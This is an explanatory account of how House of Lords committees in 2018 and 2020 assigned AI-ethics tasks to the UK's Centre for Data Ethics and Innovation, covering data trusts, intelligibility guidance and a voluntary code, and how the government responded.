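# The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in the House of Lords reports on artificial intelligence

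## The Centre, the two committees and how the Lords follow up a report

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (the CDEI, or the Centre) was a UK government body that advised ministers on the use of data and artificial intelligence (AI). The government announced it in November 2017 and launched it a year later. It had no power to make rules or impose fines. Two committees of the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament, made requests of the Centre. In April 2018 one drew up a list of tasks for it, and in December 2020 the other asked it to write national standards for ethical AI.

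Neither committee had any authority over the Centre. A select committee is a small group of members appointed by the House to look into a subject. It takes evidence and publishes a report with recommendations, and the government has to reply but does not have to agree. Ministers therefore decided whether the Centre would do what the Lords wanted, and they were free to give a task to another body or not assign it at all.

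### Where the Centre came from

In June 2017 the British Academy, which represents the humanities and social sciences, and the Royal Society, its counterpart for the natural sciences, published a joint report calling for a national body to steward data governance. When the government announced the Centre five months later, Alun Evans of the British Academy welcomed the news and recalled that proposal. The link between the proposal and the Centre is the academy's own account, though the two are closely similar.

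The government announced the Centre in the Autumn Budget of 2017. It promised a "world-first advisory body" that would work with government, regulators and industry to "lay the foundations for AI adoption", according to a passage reproduced at the time by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. The Industrial Strategy, a policy paper that ministers published the same month, added that the Centre would review how the UK governed data and AI, and advise on "ethical, safe and innovative uses" of them. From the start, the government wanted the Centre to promote both wider and more ethical use of AI, and it does not seem to have considered that these aims might conflict.

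The Centre's initial funding is usually given as £9 million. Kelly's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Crucial says House of Lords* and Computer Weekly both reported the figure in April 2018, describing it as an allocation for setting up the Centre. Neither broke it down by year, so it is a poor guide to the Centre's budget in any given year.

The government consulted the public on what the Centre should be during the year between its announcement and launch. According to SCL's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched after Government publishes response* (2018), an article from an association of technology lawyers, the consultation ran for 12 weeks between June and September 2018 and drew 104 responses. Most were broadly supportive, but several respondents doubted that the field needed another body. The government published its reply, with the Centre's final terms of reference in an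 annex, and the Centre could start work. Margot James, the minister for digital matters, made a statement about the Centre to the House of Commons on 20 November 2018, according to UK Parliament's *World first Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018).

Roger Taylor, the founder of the healthcare data business Dr Foster, chaired the founding board. Its other members included Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, and Patricia Hodgson, a former chair of the communications regulator Ofcom. SCL's list of members also includes Baroness Rock and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who had both sat on the Lords committee that drew up the Centre's first list of tasks.

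### An inquiry already under way

That committee was the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Committee). The House appointed it on 29 June 2017, about five months before the Budget, "to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in artificial intelligence". Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired the thirteen-member committee.

*AI in the UK* (2018), the only report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence ("the 2018 report"), sets out the dates of the committee's inquiry. The committee issued a call for evidence on 19 July 2017 and received 223 written submissions. It questioned 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December. Members also visited the AI company DeepMind in London, Microsoft's research laboratory and two start-ups in Cambridge, and the BBC, and had a lesson in programming a neural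 network. They asked witnesses how AI affects everyday life, what opportunities and risks it presents for the UK, how to engage the public, and what ethical issues it raises.

The government announced the Centre during the committee's inquiry, after some witnesses had already given evidence. One of them, Nicola Perrin, speaking before the Budget, complained of "a proliferation of different bodies" and asked the committee to bring some clarity "rather than suggesting yet another new body". By the time the committee wrote its report, the government had announced the Centre and two other new organisations.

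The committee's information about the Centre came from the Industrial Strategy, a speech that the Prime Minister, Theresa May, gave at Davos in January 2018, the oral evidence of a minister, Matt Hancock, and a job advertisement. Hancock described a wide remit: an ethical framework, public advocacy for the technology, advice on policy changes, standards for the use of data, and the development of data trusts (agreed legal and governance arrangements under which several parties share data safely). He was wary of giving the Centre so much to do at the start "that we are trying to boil the ocean". In January 2018 the government advertised for someone to chair an interim Centre, whose early work would inform the design of the permanent one. It added that it meant to put the Centre on a statutory footing "in due course", which would mean an Act of Parliament establishing the Centre and setting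 out its powers.

The House ordered the report to be printed on 13 March 2018, eight months before the Centre's terms of reference appeared. In June 2018 the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) still wrote of "the future Centre" in its reply, *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018). The AI Committee was assigning work to an organisation that barely existed, based on what ministers hoped it would become. In judging the recommendations, it matters that the members could not know what the Centre would have the staff or standing to do, but also that they had an unusual chance to shape it before its way of working was settled.

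### The Centre's neighbours

Most of the other new bodies originated in an independent review that the government had commissioned from the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI researcher Jérôme Pesenti, published in October 2017. Hall and Pesenti wanted an AI Council to help "coordinate and grow AI in the UK". The government then planned an industry-led council to advise it and promote the uptake of AI across the economy. Pesenti told the committee that the council's members should come from industry, academia and government, with one or two representatives of large companies and of start-ups.

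Ministers created the Office for AI to support the council and manage AI policy across government. BEIS shared this team of civil servants with the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS).

The Alan Turing Institute had opened in 2015 as a national centre for data science, and on the recommendation of Hall and Pesenti the government now made it the national research centre for AI as well. Hancock told the AI Committee why ministers had created a new organisation for ethics rather than giving that work to the institute. They wanted the institute to accept sponsorship from industry and to develop AI directly for companies, so they did not want it to "do the thinking on the ethics" at the same time.

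The Information Commissioner's Office, which was older than any of these, is the UK's data protection regulator. It enforces the law on how organisations handle personal data, and people could already go there with complaints about the use of their data. The AI Committee noticed that a person might have a complaint about AI unrelated to data protection, and that it was unclear who would hear it. The Centre was not an obvious candidate because it was an adviser.

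The members worried that the work of so many organisations on related problems would overlap. They recommended that the Office for AI co-ordinate the others, and that the new bodies agree their work programmes with one another every quarter.

### From report to follow-up

The AI Committee was what the Lords now call a special inquiry committee and, until 2019–20, called an ad hoc committee. The House sets up each one to study a single issue and normally dissolves it once it has published its report. Randalls Monitoring's *Lords Special Inquiry Committees* (2025) puts their typical lifespan at around ten months and the typical size of a Lords select committee at twelve members, so the AI Committee was close to average.

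The government then responds to the report. A later special inquiry committee gave ministers two months to do so, according to UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes*. The response to the AI Committee took a little over ten weeks. The committee published its report on 16 April 2018, and UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives 28 June as the date the response was received. In such responses, the department prints the committee's recommendations in order, singly or in small groups, and writes its answer under each. This makes it fairly easy to see which requests the government accepted and which it did not answer directly.

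The House debates the report after the response. On 19 November 2018 Lord Clement-Jones moved that the House "takes note" of the report, a form of motion that lets members discuss a document without voting on its recommendations. Hansard, the official record of what members say in Parliament, includes the debate as *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018). The debate took place one day before the Commons statement on the Centre's launch.

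Under the old rules, the matter ended there. If ministers accepted a recommendation and then did nothing, the committee that had made it no longer existed to ask why. Individual members could ask questions, but they had no committee staff and could not call witnesses.

The House of Lords Liaison Committee took up this problem in a review of the whole committee system, which it began in January 2018. The committee is permanent, and its *Review of investigative and scrutiny committees* (2020) lists its duties, which include sharing out resources between the other committees, reviewing their work and considering requests for new ad hoc committees. Its chair, Lord McFall, presented the results to the House on 3 October 2019. He said that one of the two main criticisms of special inquiries was "the limited capacity for follow-up once the committee had disbanded".

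His remedy, which the House agreed to, is set out in Hansard's *Review of Investigative and Scrutiny Committees (Liaison Committee Report)* (2019). It works like this:

1. Some time after the report comes out, the former chair of the special inquiry committee asks the Liaison Committee to hold a few evidence sessions on what has happened to the recommendations.
2. If the Liaison Committee accepts the case, it co-opts the former chair and three former members.
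3. The enlarged committee hears witnesses and publishes a short report.
4. The government has to respond to that report in the usual way.

The AI inquiry was the first to go through the follow-up procedure, according to Wired-Gov's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence* (2020). On 14 October 2020 the Liaison Committee questioned two ministers, Amanda Solloway and Caroline Dinenage, and Lorna Gratton, a co-head of the Office for AI. The committee had already heard from the AI Council and the Information Commissioner's Office. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020) shows that five former members of the AI Committee were present, one more than the procedure provided for. Lord McFall opened the session and then handed the questions to Lord Clement-Jones, who remarked to Gratton that government is "notoriously difficult to co-ordinate"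 and asked how it felt. She thought they were making really good progress but still had a lot to do. Baroness Rock and the Bishop of Oxford also asked questions, and the bishop mentioned that he worked with the Centre.

The follow-up report came out on 18 December 2020. UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020) correctly attributes it to the Liaison Committee, which wrote it with the help of former members of the AI Committee. The AI Committee itself published one report, in 2018. Two months after the follow-up, the government misattributed it in the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), addressing the reply to Lord Clement-Jones and thanking the "Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence" for its recent report. The mistake is understandable,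 given who had asked the questions.

The Lords did not debate the follow-up report until 25 May 2022, seventeen months after its publication and more than four years after the first requests to the Centre. Lord Clement-Jones introduced the debate in Grand Committee, which sits away from the main chamber (Hansard, 2022). The Liaison Committee had recommended, in the same review that created the follow-up procedure, that debates on committee reports should usually take place within three months of publication.

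### Dates and documents

- **16 April 2018:** *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* (AI Committee, HL Paper 100)
- **28 June 2018:** government response to the 2018 report (Cm 9645)
- **19 November 2018:** House of Lords debate on the 2018 report
- **20 November 2018:** Commons statement on the launch of the Centre
- **14 October 2020:** Liaison Committee evidence session with ministers
- **18 December 2020:** *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* (Liaison Committee, HL Paper 196)
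- **22 February 2021:** government response to the 2020 follow-up (Command Paper 390)
- **25 May 2022:** Grand Committee debate on the 2020 follow-up

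## The data-sharing and guidance tasks of the 2018 report

Appendix 9 of the 2018 report is a table in which the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence named the body that should lead on each recommendation meant for the government's AI organisations. The table roughly shows how much the committee expected of the Centre.

| Body | Tasks | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| The Centre | 5 | Representation in data trusts; guidance on sharing public data; tools for data sharing and privacy; guidance on intelligibility; the AI code |
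| Office for AI | 5 | A national policy framework; co-ordination; a bulletin board for public-sector problems; access to public datasets; gaps in regulation |
| AI Council | 4 | Oversight of the framework; telling people when AI makes decisions about them; what helps or hinders business use; industry standards on intelligibility |
| Alan Turing Institute | 3 | Conversion courses; a wider range of PhD applicants; advice on university spin-outs |

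By this count the Centre ties with the Office for AI for the most tasks, but the Office for AI had more control because it was to write the national framework and co-ordinate the other bodies. The Centre was to share two of its five tasks: access to public data with the Office for AI, and intelligibility with the AI Council. It was central to the committee's proposals on ethics but fairly marginal to the rest, which dealt with skills, investment, health and weapons. In its June 2018 reply, BEIS numbered the committee's conclusions and recommendations from 1 to 74 and counted nine that concerned the Centre.

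BEIS printed those nine together at the end of its response and admitted that it had answered them elsewhere only in part or not at all. It explained that the public consultation on the Centre's role was still to come. Afterwards the Centre would choose its projects "in dialogue with the Government", and the committee's ideas would inform that choice. It was sensible to consult before fixing a work programme, but it meant that ministers did not commit the Centre to any of the tasks below in the form the committee had asked for. This general statement was the entire answer to the committee's suggestion that the Centre and the Alan Turing Institute advise researchers on how others might misuse their work (paragraph 328).

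### A voice for people in data trusts

Paragraph 82, on data trusts, is the fullest example of what happened to a request. AI developers need large datasets, but the organisations that hold them are often reluctant to share. Hall and Pesenti proposed data trusts to address this. They meant "a set of relationships underpinned by a repeatable framework", rather than a new legal entity, so that each new partnership would not have to start from nothing.

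The AI Committee welcomed the idea but noticed that the agreement would be between organisations, so people whose personal data went into a trust would have no way to influence its decisions. Some witnesses had instead used the term for a co-operative that individuals could opt into and help to govern. (The report credits this version to Hall and Pesenti, apparently by mistake, since the committee's complaint was that their trusts gave individuals no such role.) The committee therefore recommended that, as data trusts developed under the Centre's guidance, they should provide for individuals to be represented, through regular consultation, "personal data representatives" or some other means.

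BEIS promised to consider governance structures that would represent the "individuals and organisations concerned". That comes close to agreement, although the organisations already had a voice. The answer did not mention the Centre, but elsewhere in the response BEIS described it as a future partner of the Office for AI in designing data trusts, a lesser role than guiding their development. Work had also started without the Centre. In their covering letter, Gyimah and James (2018), the two ministers responsible, told Lord Clement-Jones that a government team had already done research, scoping and planning for data trusts.

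The practical work went to the Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit organisation that promotes wider and more trustworthy access to data. The Office for AI and Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, paid for three pilots, which ran from December 2018 to the end of March 2019:

- **Wildlife:** images and shipping invoices that could train software to help border officers recognise illegal animal products.
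- **Food waste:** measurements held by food manufacturers and retailers.
- **Greenwich:** data on parking and electric-vehicle charging, and on the heating of a council-owned block of social housing, in a project with the Greater London Authority.

The Centre's part in this was small. Its chair, Roger Taylor, co-chaired a 15-member reference group that met online four times and commented on the pilots, according to the Open Data Institute's *Data Trust Exploration Group* (2019). The minutes of the second meeting, in the same source, record his apologies for absence and that the ODI and the government had begun looking for pilot projects in the summer of 2018, months before the Centre's launch.

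The Greenwich pilot came closest to what worried the committee, because sensors would record how tenants heated their homes and the council, their landlord, was one of the organisations behind the scheme. In *Could "data trusts" increase trust in data?*, Involve, a charity that promotes public participation, describes asking a group of Londoners about their hopes and fears for such a trust.

The ODI also commissioned a study of how data trusts should make decisions. Some of the organisations providing data expected a vote or a veto over each use. Bunting and Lansdell (2019), in *Designing decision making processes for data trusts*, accepted that this could work for a few parties with similar interests. They argued that in a larger group the most powerful or best-informed members would tend to dominate, and that in Greenwich a majority might undermine residents' rights. They preferred to let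 the trust decide, provided that it consulted the people affected and showed them how it had weighed their interests. For contentious decisions they recommended deliberation, in which a range of participants work through a defined question together. They acknowledged that nothing gets done if too many people hold a veto, but that a trust with too much discretion may neglect the people it is supposed to protect.

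This was a serious answer to the committee's question, and closer to "regular consultation" than to personal representatives. But nobody put it into practice. Bunting and Lansdell did not specify a full process for any of the three pilots, because the purposes and values of all of them still needed work. The Open Data Institute nevertheless concluded in April 2019 that data trusts give individuals a greater "say" over data about them than they have in other dealings with large organisations. Since the pilots had produced designs rather than working trusts, this conclusion is about how a trust ought to operate. The pilots also did not address much of the difficulty. Some of their data was not personal, and the Open Data Institute reported that people in the reference group were concerned about using data trusts for personal data.

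The ODI's lawyers also advised that a trust cannot hold data as property under existing law, which made trust law unsuitable. In *Data trusts in 2020*, Hardinges describes the dispute that followed. Ben McFarlane, a law professor, suggested that a trust could hold people's *rights* over data, even if it could not hold the data. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence had proposed similar "bottom-up" trusts, in which people pool their rights and appoint a trustee to exercise them. That would give individuals much more than a right to be consulted, although Bunting and Lansdell pointed out that members would still disagree with one another. The ODI mostly worked with organisations that already held data. It thought other legal forms could impose the same duty of loyalty on whoever looked after the data, so it did not wait for the legal dispute to be resolved.

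In October 2020 Taylor told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that "we do not do nearly enough" with tools such as data trusts. The 2020 follow-up said that their development "must pick up pace" and that the AI Council should inform the policy. In its reply of February 2021 the UK Government cited further work by the ODI, and a project on legal mechanisms by the AI Council and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI. It also announced a £2.6 million project to model the use of data trusts in tackling online harms. Its answer on data trusts gave the Centre no role.

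### Releasing public data

The AI Committee was also concerned that small AI companies could not match the datasets of large, mostly American technology firms. Public data might narrow the gap. Transport for London releases its data through a single point of access, with terms of use and privacy controls. Witnesses told the committee that this had led to apps such as Citymapper. In paragraph 85 the committee asked the Centre for guidance on similar approaches. It asked the Office for AI and the GovTech Catalyst, a government team that funded firms to work on public-sector problems, to ensure that data in demand became available responsibly.

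BEIS answered only the second request and did not mention any guidance from the Centre. It favoured opening up key datasets, increasingly through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data directly from another. It also said that the Office for AI was working with the GovTech Catalyst.

The Centre eventually published a report on data sharing in the public sector. Taylor mentioned it in his evidence to the House of Lords Liaison Committee and argued that the country was not using data as well as it could for the public good. He blamed culture, "real fear and uncertainty", and a failure to explain clearly how data is used and how privacy is protected. These problems are related to what the committee wanted in 2018, but they are different from the problem of how to publish data in a form that a start-up can use.

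### Data portability beyond banking

Data portability means that customers can take their data from one service to another, which makes it easier to leave a provider. Open Banking was the leading British example. From 13 January 2018, UK-regulated banks had to share customers' financial data with third parties, such as budgeting apps, through open APIs, but only with the customer's express permission. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was about to create a more general right to portability, though only for personal data that people had provided themselves.

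In paragraph 87 the AI Committee asked the Centre to investigate the Open Banking model "as a matter of urgency" and to aim for similar standard frameworks outside finance. It also asked the Centre to create other tools for sharing data and protecting privacy, and to encourage others to do so. The academic Mercedes Bunz, a witness, had warned the committee that data portability for individuals would never produce datasets large enough to build a business on, so the request for other tools mattered for AI at least as much as the request about Open Banking.

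BEIS answered the first half of the recommendation by pointing to a separate government review. A recent green paper on consumer markets had announced a "Smart Data Review", in which the government would study existing portability schemes and consider how to apply the Open Banking approach in other regulated markets. This was the most positive of the replies on data, but the review had a narrower purpose, which was to strengthen competition and help consumers find better deals, and it covered only regulated markets. BEIS did not give the Centre a role in the review, and its answer did not address the other tools.

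### What public data is worth

Paragraph 88 is missing from Appendix 9, probably because the AI Committee addressed it mainly to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Several witnesses thought that public bodies were making one-off deals with companies and getting too little in return. The entrepreneur Mike Lynch feared that AI firms would receive unique NHS data for nothing and later hold the health service "to ransom" when selling it the resulting products. The committee had asked two ministers about the value of public and personal data and noted that they did not answer.

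The committee recommended that the ICO work with the Centre on setting up data trusts, and help prepare guidance that public bodies could use to estimate the value of their data before negotiating. The guidance might draw on earlier cases in which public data had produced commercial value for the public good. The committee also wanted the ICO to have powers to review the terms of significant deals.

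BEIS agreed that public data had commercial value and that knowing this value could inform negotiations, but said the right models needed more research. It said the Centre, the Office for AI and the AI Council would explore how businesses of all sizes could use public data fairly. This addressed companies' access to the data rather than the price public bodies should get for it. BEIS did not mention new powers for the ICO. The health department had separately begun work on how the UK could gain value from access to patient data, which was closer to what the committee had in mind.

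The ICO and the Centre both took part in the ODI's reference group, so they had some contact over data trusts. In October 2020 the deputy information commissioner, Simon McDougall, told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that a code of practice on data sharing was imminent. He presented it as part of the ICO's guidance on data protection and did not mention valuation.

### Guidance on intelligibility

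The last of these tasks produced the clearest disagreement. In deep learning, data passes through many layers of processing, and even a system's developers may not know which factors led to a particular result. The AI Committee distinguished two remedies, *technical transparency* and *explainability*. Technical transparency lets experts inspect how a system works, for example by reading its source code. Explainability means the system can give the information and logic behind a decision in a form people can follow. The committee thought full technical transparency difficult or even impossible for some systems, and usually less helpful to the public than an explanation.

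The committee's witnesses disagreed about how intelligible AI systems should have to be. Some thought it unrealistic to hold AI to a higher standard than human decision-makers, whose reasoning can also be obscure. Experts from the University of Edinburgh suggested licensing critical systems on the results of standardised tests, regardless of how the systems worked internally. The committee, however, considered it unacceptable to deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if this delayed some uses of deep learning. In paragraph 106 it asked the Centre to write guidance on intelligibility in consultation with the Alan Turing Institute and standards bodies. Developers would then agree standards for their own sectors under the AI Council.

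BEIS warned that too much emphasis on transparency might deter the use of AI and, in health care, might deny patients an important part of their treatment. The health department objected to the breadth of the recommendation because many important medical uses, including diagnostics, would rely on deep learning. It preferred other ways to explain the outputs of black-box systems, such as showing how heavily an algorithm weighs each input, or using counterfactuals, which describe what would have had to be different for the outcome to change.

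This reply only partly addressed the committee's position, since the committee had made the same point about technical transparency, and counterfactuals are a kind of explanation. The two sides actually disagreed over whether a useful system should be held back until its decisions could be explained. The health department had a fair case here, because delay can also harm patients. But none of this was a reason not to write guidance, and BEIS did not say who would write it.

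In October 2020, McDougall told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute had published their joint work on explainability within the past year. As a regulator, the ICO was in some ways a better choice than the Centre, but the safeguards on automated decisions in data protection law were narrower than the committee wanted. Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, had told the AI Committee that they applied only to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas in practice people make most important decisions with a computer's help. McDougall was less worried about the limits of the ICO's remit. He said most of the difficult cases he saw involved personal data, and he did not feel there was "a really big gap to address".

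## From a voluntary AI code to national standards

The AI Committee's broadest task for the Centre was to write a code of conduct for everyone who develops or uses AI. The committee set out this proposal in the last pages of its 2018 report (paragraphs 404 to 420), beginning with the number of similar documents that already existed. IBM had three principles for AI, and Sage, which makes accounting software, had five. The British Standards Institution had published a guide to the ethical design of robots. The innovation charity Nesta had just drafted ten principles for public bodies that make decisions with algorithms.

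Witnesses thought the efforts were too scattered. Kriti Sharma had taken Sage's principles to 1,500 AI developers in London, but she told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that this would not work if companies did it "in silos alone". She wanted the government to help settle on an "ultimate checklist" and pass it to industry bodies. It was also unclear what the principles changed inside a company. The members asked Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia how it made sure its staff knew and followed its principles. He struggled to answer, because "as a technologist it is not my core thinking", and the members doubted that he was alone in this.

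The government had tried something similar for its own data scientists in May 2016, when it published a Data Science Ethical Framework. Its six principles included starting from a clear public benefit and using the least intrusive data and tools that would do the job. The committee found that little had happened to it since. There was also a commercial argument for a code. Some organisations were reluctant to share data with companies because they did not know what was acceptable, particularly after the controversy over a London NHS trust's deal with DeepMind.

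### Five principles and a seal of approval

The committee suggested five principles as a starting point:

1. People should develop AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity.
2. AI should be intelligible and fair.
3. Nobody should use AI to weaken people's privacy or their rights over data, whether as individuals, families or communities.
4. Every citizen is entitled to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI, mentally, emotionally and economically.
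5. Nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

These principles are uneven. Hardly anyone would object to the first, but it seems difficult to prove that a company had broken it. The fourth is a duty of the state more than something a software firm could sign up to. The committee expected the detail beneath the principles to have most of the practical effect. This would include guidance for whole organisations, questions and checklists for the people who design, build and use AI systems, and concrete examples. Organisations would have to consider setting up an ethical advisory board, but would not have to set one up. Some sectors would have their own versions of the code, with similar language and branding.

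In paragraph 420 the committee asked the Centre to draw up and promote this "AI code", with input from the AI Council and the Alan Turing Institute and "with a degree of urgency". The code would apply to public and private organisations. The committee did not want it to be statutory, "at least initially", but thought it could later become the basis of statutory regulation if necessary.

Signing would be voluntary, but consumers needed to trust that somebody outside the company was checking. The committee suggested that a suitable organisation, such as the Centre, could oversee the signatories and advise them on how to improve. In extreme cases it might withdraw its "seal of approval". This power was the most ambitious part of the design, since it would have let an advisory body embarrass a company in public. However, the seal and the five principles appeared only in the body of the report,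 not in its numbered recommendations, so ministers did not have to respond to either.

### Whether a voluntary code could work

The entrepreneur Mike Lynch told the AI Committee that nobody could create voluntary measures for AI while there was "no agreement and precedent" about what companies may do with it. He argued that different people would settle the open questions differently, so law and regulation were needed. Eileen Burbidge, a technology investor, thought that companies that have ethics boards, review their policies and understand their own principles would attract customers and partners more readily than less open companies.

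Lynch and Burbidge were addressing different problems. Lynch argued that a company cannot follow a norm that nobody has settled. A code could help by writing the norm down, although principles as general as the committee's would leave most of his questions open. Burbidge's argument was about motive, and it depends on customers being able to tell a well-governed company from one that merely says it is. The seal might have helped them do so, but it would have done less where the person affected is not the customer, such as a job applicant, who does not choose the software that sifts the applications. The committee mostly sided with Burbidge, but it conceded something to Lynch by suggesting that the code might one day become law.

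medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of health records, had a different objection. In medConfidential's *Response to the House of Lords AI Select Committee Report*, its co-ordinator Sam Smith pointed out that public bodies already have to follow the law and that "any tools sold to them must meet those legal obligations". He expected this requirement to produce tools that everyone could reuse. That is a reasonable argument about the public sector, but it does little for people affected by private companies' systems.

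### The reply of June 2018

In the government's response, BEIS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation in paragraph 420, and its answer did not mention a code. BEIS wrote that some "high level themes" were emerging around the ethical use of data and AI, many of them "not inherently new or unique". The rest of the answer was a general statement about the Centre, also printed at the end of the response, which left the choice of projects until after the consultation.

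The Centre never issued the code. Its chair, Roger Taylor, knew what the Lords had wanted, and said in evidence published by UK Parliament that the Centre's first priority was to show that it was "an effective answer" to issues raised by the AI Committee, among others. The Centre had £2.5 million for the first 12 months, a small budget for an organisation that might have had to inspect companies across the whole economy. The government had commissioned other work from it too, including a large review of bias in algorithms.

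Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford calls for agreed principles* (2020) records that the Bishop was still asking in February 2020 for agreed principles by which to judge public-centred uses of AI. He had helped to propose five such principles, and he now sat on the board of the Centre, which was supposed to turn them into a code.

More guidance might not have been enough in any case. That same week the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on ethical standards, published a report on AI in the public sector. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 12th February 2020* (2020), a web page of republished parliamentary records, includes a summary of the report by a speaker in the bishop's debate. According to the speaker, public bodies already had data protection law, a data ethics framework, international principles and guidelines on using AI, but the committee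 found that openness, accountability and objectivity were not embedded in their use of AI.

### Measuring bias and checking systems

In October 2020, Carly Kind, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told the House of Lords Liaison Committee, which was taking evidence for its follow-up, that 100 ethical codes and guidelines had appeared since the original inquiry began. She thought there was now general consensus on the principles, but that words such as fairness had no single meaning. She gave the example of the dispute over that summer's A-level results, when an algorithm helped set the grades of pupils whose exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. She said that self-regulation had not kept up, and that members of the public told her institute "time and time again" that their trust depended on external oversight.

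Taylor agreed that the difficulty lay in applying principles. He said there were some gaps in the law, notably on social media, but much more often the law existed and "nobody quite knows how to apply" it to the new technology. He gave the example of bias, which has many definitions, and said an organisation that measured its algorithm against them would "definitely" find that it failed at least one.

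For example, suppose that 80 of every 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 60 of every 100 in another. A lender whose algorithm predicted repayment perfectly would approve exactly those people, and so would fail a test that requires equal approval rates. To pass, the lender would have to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who would not. A checklist cannot remove this choice between accurate decisions and equal approval rates. Taylor concluded that a responsible organisation has to be open about how it makes the decision and confident that it is making it appropriately. He added that companies that do not know how to do this may avoid using AI at all.

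Taylor also discussed assurance, which means checking a system and giving other people reliable evidence about it, much as an auditor does with a company's accounts. He warned against treating assurance as a one-off test after which a system is "good to go". He wanted careful monitoring, and boards with the skills to understand what their algorithms were doing. Simon McDougall of the ICO made the related point that many machine-learning systems keep changing after launch.

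This is a problem for the 2018 idea of a seal, because a meaningful seal would have required repeated inspections. Kind nevertheless wanted something similar. She complained that companies were testing technologies on the public, and thought that people would not trust self-driving cars or facial recognition without "a stamp of approval through a regulatory mechanism". A technology can be both approved before launch and monitored afterwards, but approval requires an authority that can refuse it, and the Centre did not have that power.

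Wendy Hall, who had given evidence earlier that morning, put more weight on companies' responsibilities. "We have to self-regulate," she said, according to Computer Weekly's *Public data should not be held by US tech giants*. She also suggested that regulators develop simple frameworks and audit arrangements, and predicted that accountants, actuaries and lawyers would build careers auditing algorithms.

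### National standards in two frameworks

In paragraph 32 of the 2020 follow-up, the Liaison Committee wrote that the conversation should move from "what are the ethics" to how to instil them in AI systems. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, the committee wanted national standards because ethical standards left entirely to self-regulation might be neither uniform nor enforceable, and because the government's existing guidance covered only the public sector. That guidance could not serve as a countrywide framework that developers could apply, the public could understand and the UK could offer to other countries as a model.

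In paragraph 34 the committee therefore asked the Centre to "establish and publish national standards". The standards would have two frameworks, one for developing AI ethically, which would cover prejudice and bias, and one for the ethical use of AI by policymakers and businesses.

| | AI code (2018) | National standards (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| **Author** | The Centre, with input from the AI Council and the Alan Turing Institute | The Centre |
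| **Audience** | Public and private organisations that develop or adopt AI | Developers in one framework; policymakers and businesses in the other |
| **Content** | Five suggested principles, checklists and worked examples | Practical expectations for each stage; no draft text |
| **Oversight** | Possibly the Centre, with a seal that it could withdraw | No overseer named in the recommendation |
| **Force** | Voluntary, but a possible basis for later law | Not specified |

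The 2020 request for national standards was in some ways weaker than the earlier request for a voluntary code. It did not include signatories or a seal, or mention a later statute. The committee thought that cross-cutting regulation could not, for the time being, deal with the challenges of AI. The new request had the clear advantage of separating the people who build a system from those who buy and use it, since the two groups face different risks and control different things.

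techUK, the technology industry's trade association, responded on the day of publication. It wanted any work on standards to begin by mapping those that already existed, to avoid duplicating them, and to include proper consultation. After 100 codes in three years, this was sensible advice.

Any checking of compliance would fall to the existing regulators, and Taylor had told the committee that some of them had much more to learn than others. In paragraph 61 the committee asked the ICO to develop a training course for regulators' staff on the ethical use of public data and AI. The Centre, the Office for AI and the Alan Turing Institute would contribute, and the Office for AI would monitor how many regulators took it up. The course was to be ready and in use by July 2021, seven months later. Regulators would then be able to judge risks, "assess ethical compliance" and advise their sectors.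 They would presumably have used the Centre's standards for this, although the recommendations do not make the connection.

### The reply of February 2021

The UK Government answered the request for national standards by listing guidance it already had, the Data Ethics Framework and a guide to using AI in the public sector. This was a poor answer because the Liaison Committee had explained that public-sector guidance could not meet this need, and the Committee on Standards in Public Life had found a year earlier that such guidance was not working well enough even in the public sector.

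The government did not promise that the Centre would write any standards. It was reviewing the Centre's future functions and planned three: monitoring AI, working with partners, and piloting possible interventions. The government did make one useful promise, that the Government Digital Service would explore a way to make the public sector's use of algorithms more transparent.

The government passed the training proposal to a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations. A sub-group under the ICO, with the Centre as a member, would identify gaps and consider what training regulators needed. Asking regulators what they needed before designing a course was fair, but the government said only that this work "may result" in one. It gave no date, though the committee's deadline was five months away.

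The question was still open in 2023. In *Lord Evans to Minister for AI*, Evans, who chaired the Committee on Standards in Public Life, asked what the government planned to do to help existing regulators deal with AI effectively.

### What the Centre produced instead

The Centre did produce three substantial pieces of work on the same problems. The first was its review of bias in algorithmic decision-making. In February 2020 a minister told the Lords that the review covered policing, financial services, recruitment and local government because these sectors make significant decisions about individuals, according to Parallel Parliament's *Algorithms* (2020). The minister expected the report in March. According to SCL's *CDEI* (2020), the pandemic delayed it until November, and it contained formal recommendations to the government and advice for regulators and industry.

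The review came out three weeks before the 2020 follow-up, so it cannot have been a response to the request for standards. It did cover prejudice and bias, the subject that the Liaison Committee singled out for its first framework. But it recommended action to ministers rather than setting a standard that developers could apply. The Centre's main proposal was a mandatory duty of transparency on public bodies that use algorithms in significant decisions about people. In February 2021 the government said only that it would respond "in due course".

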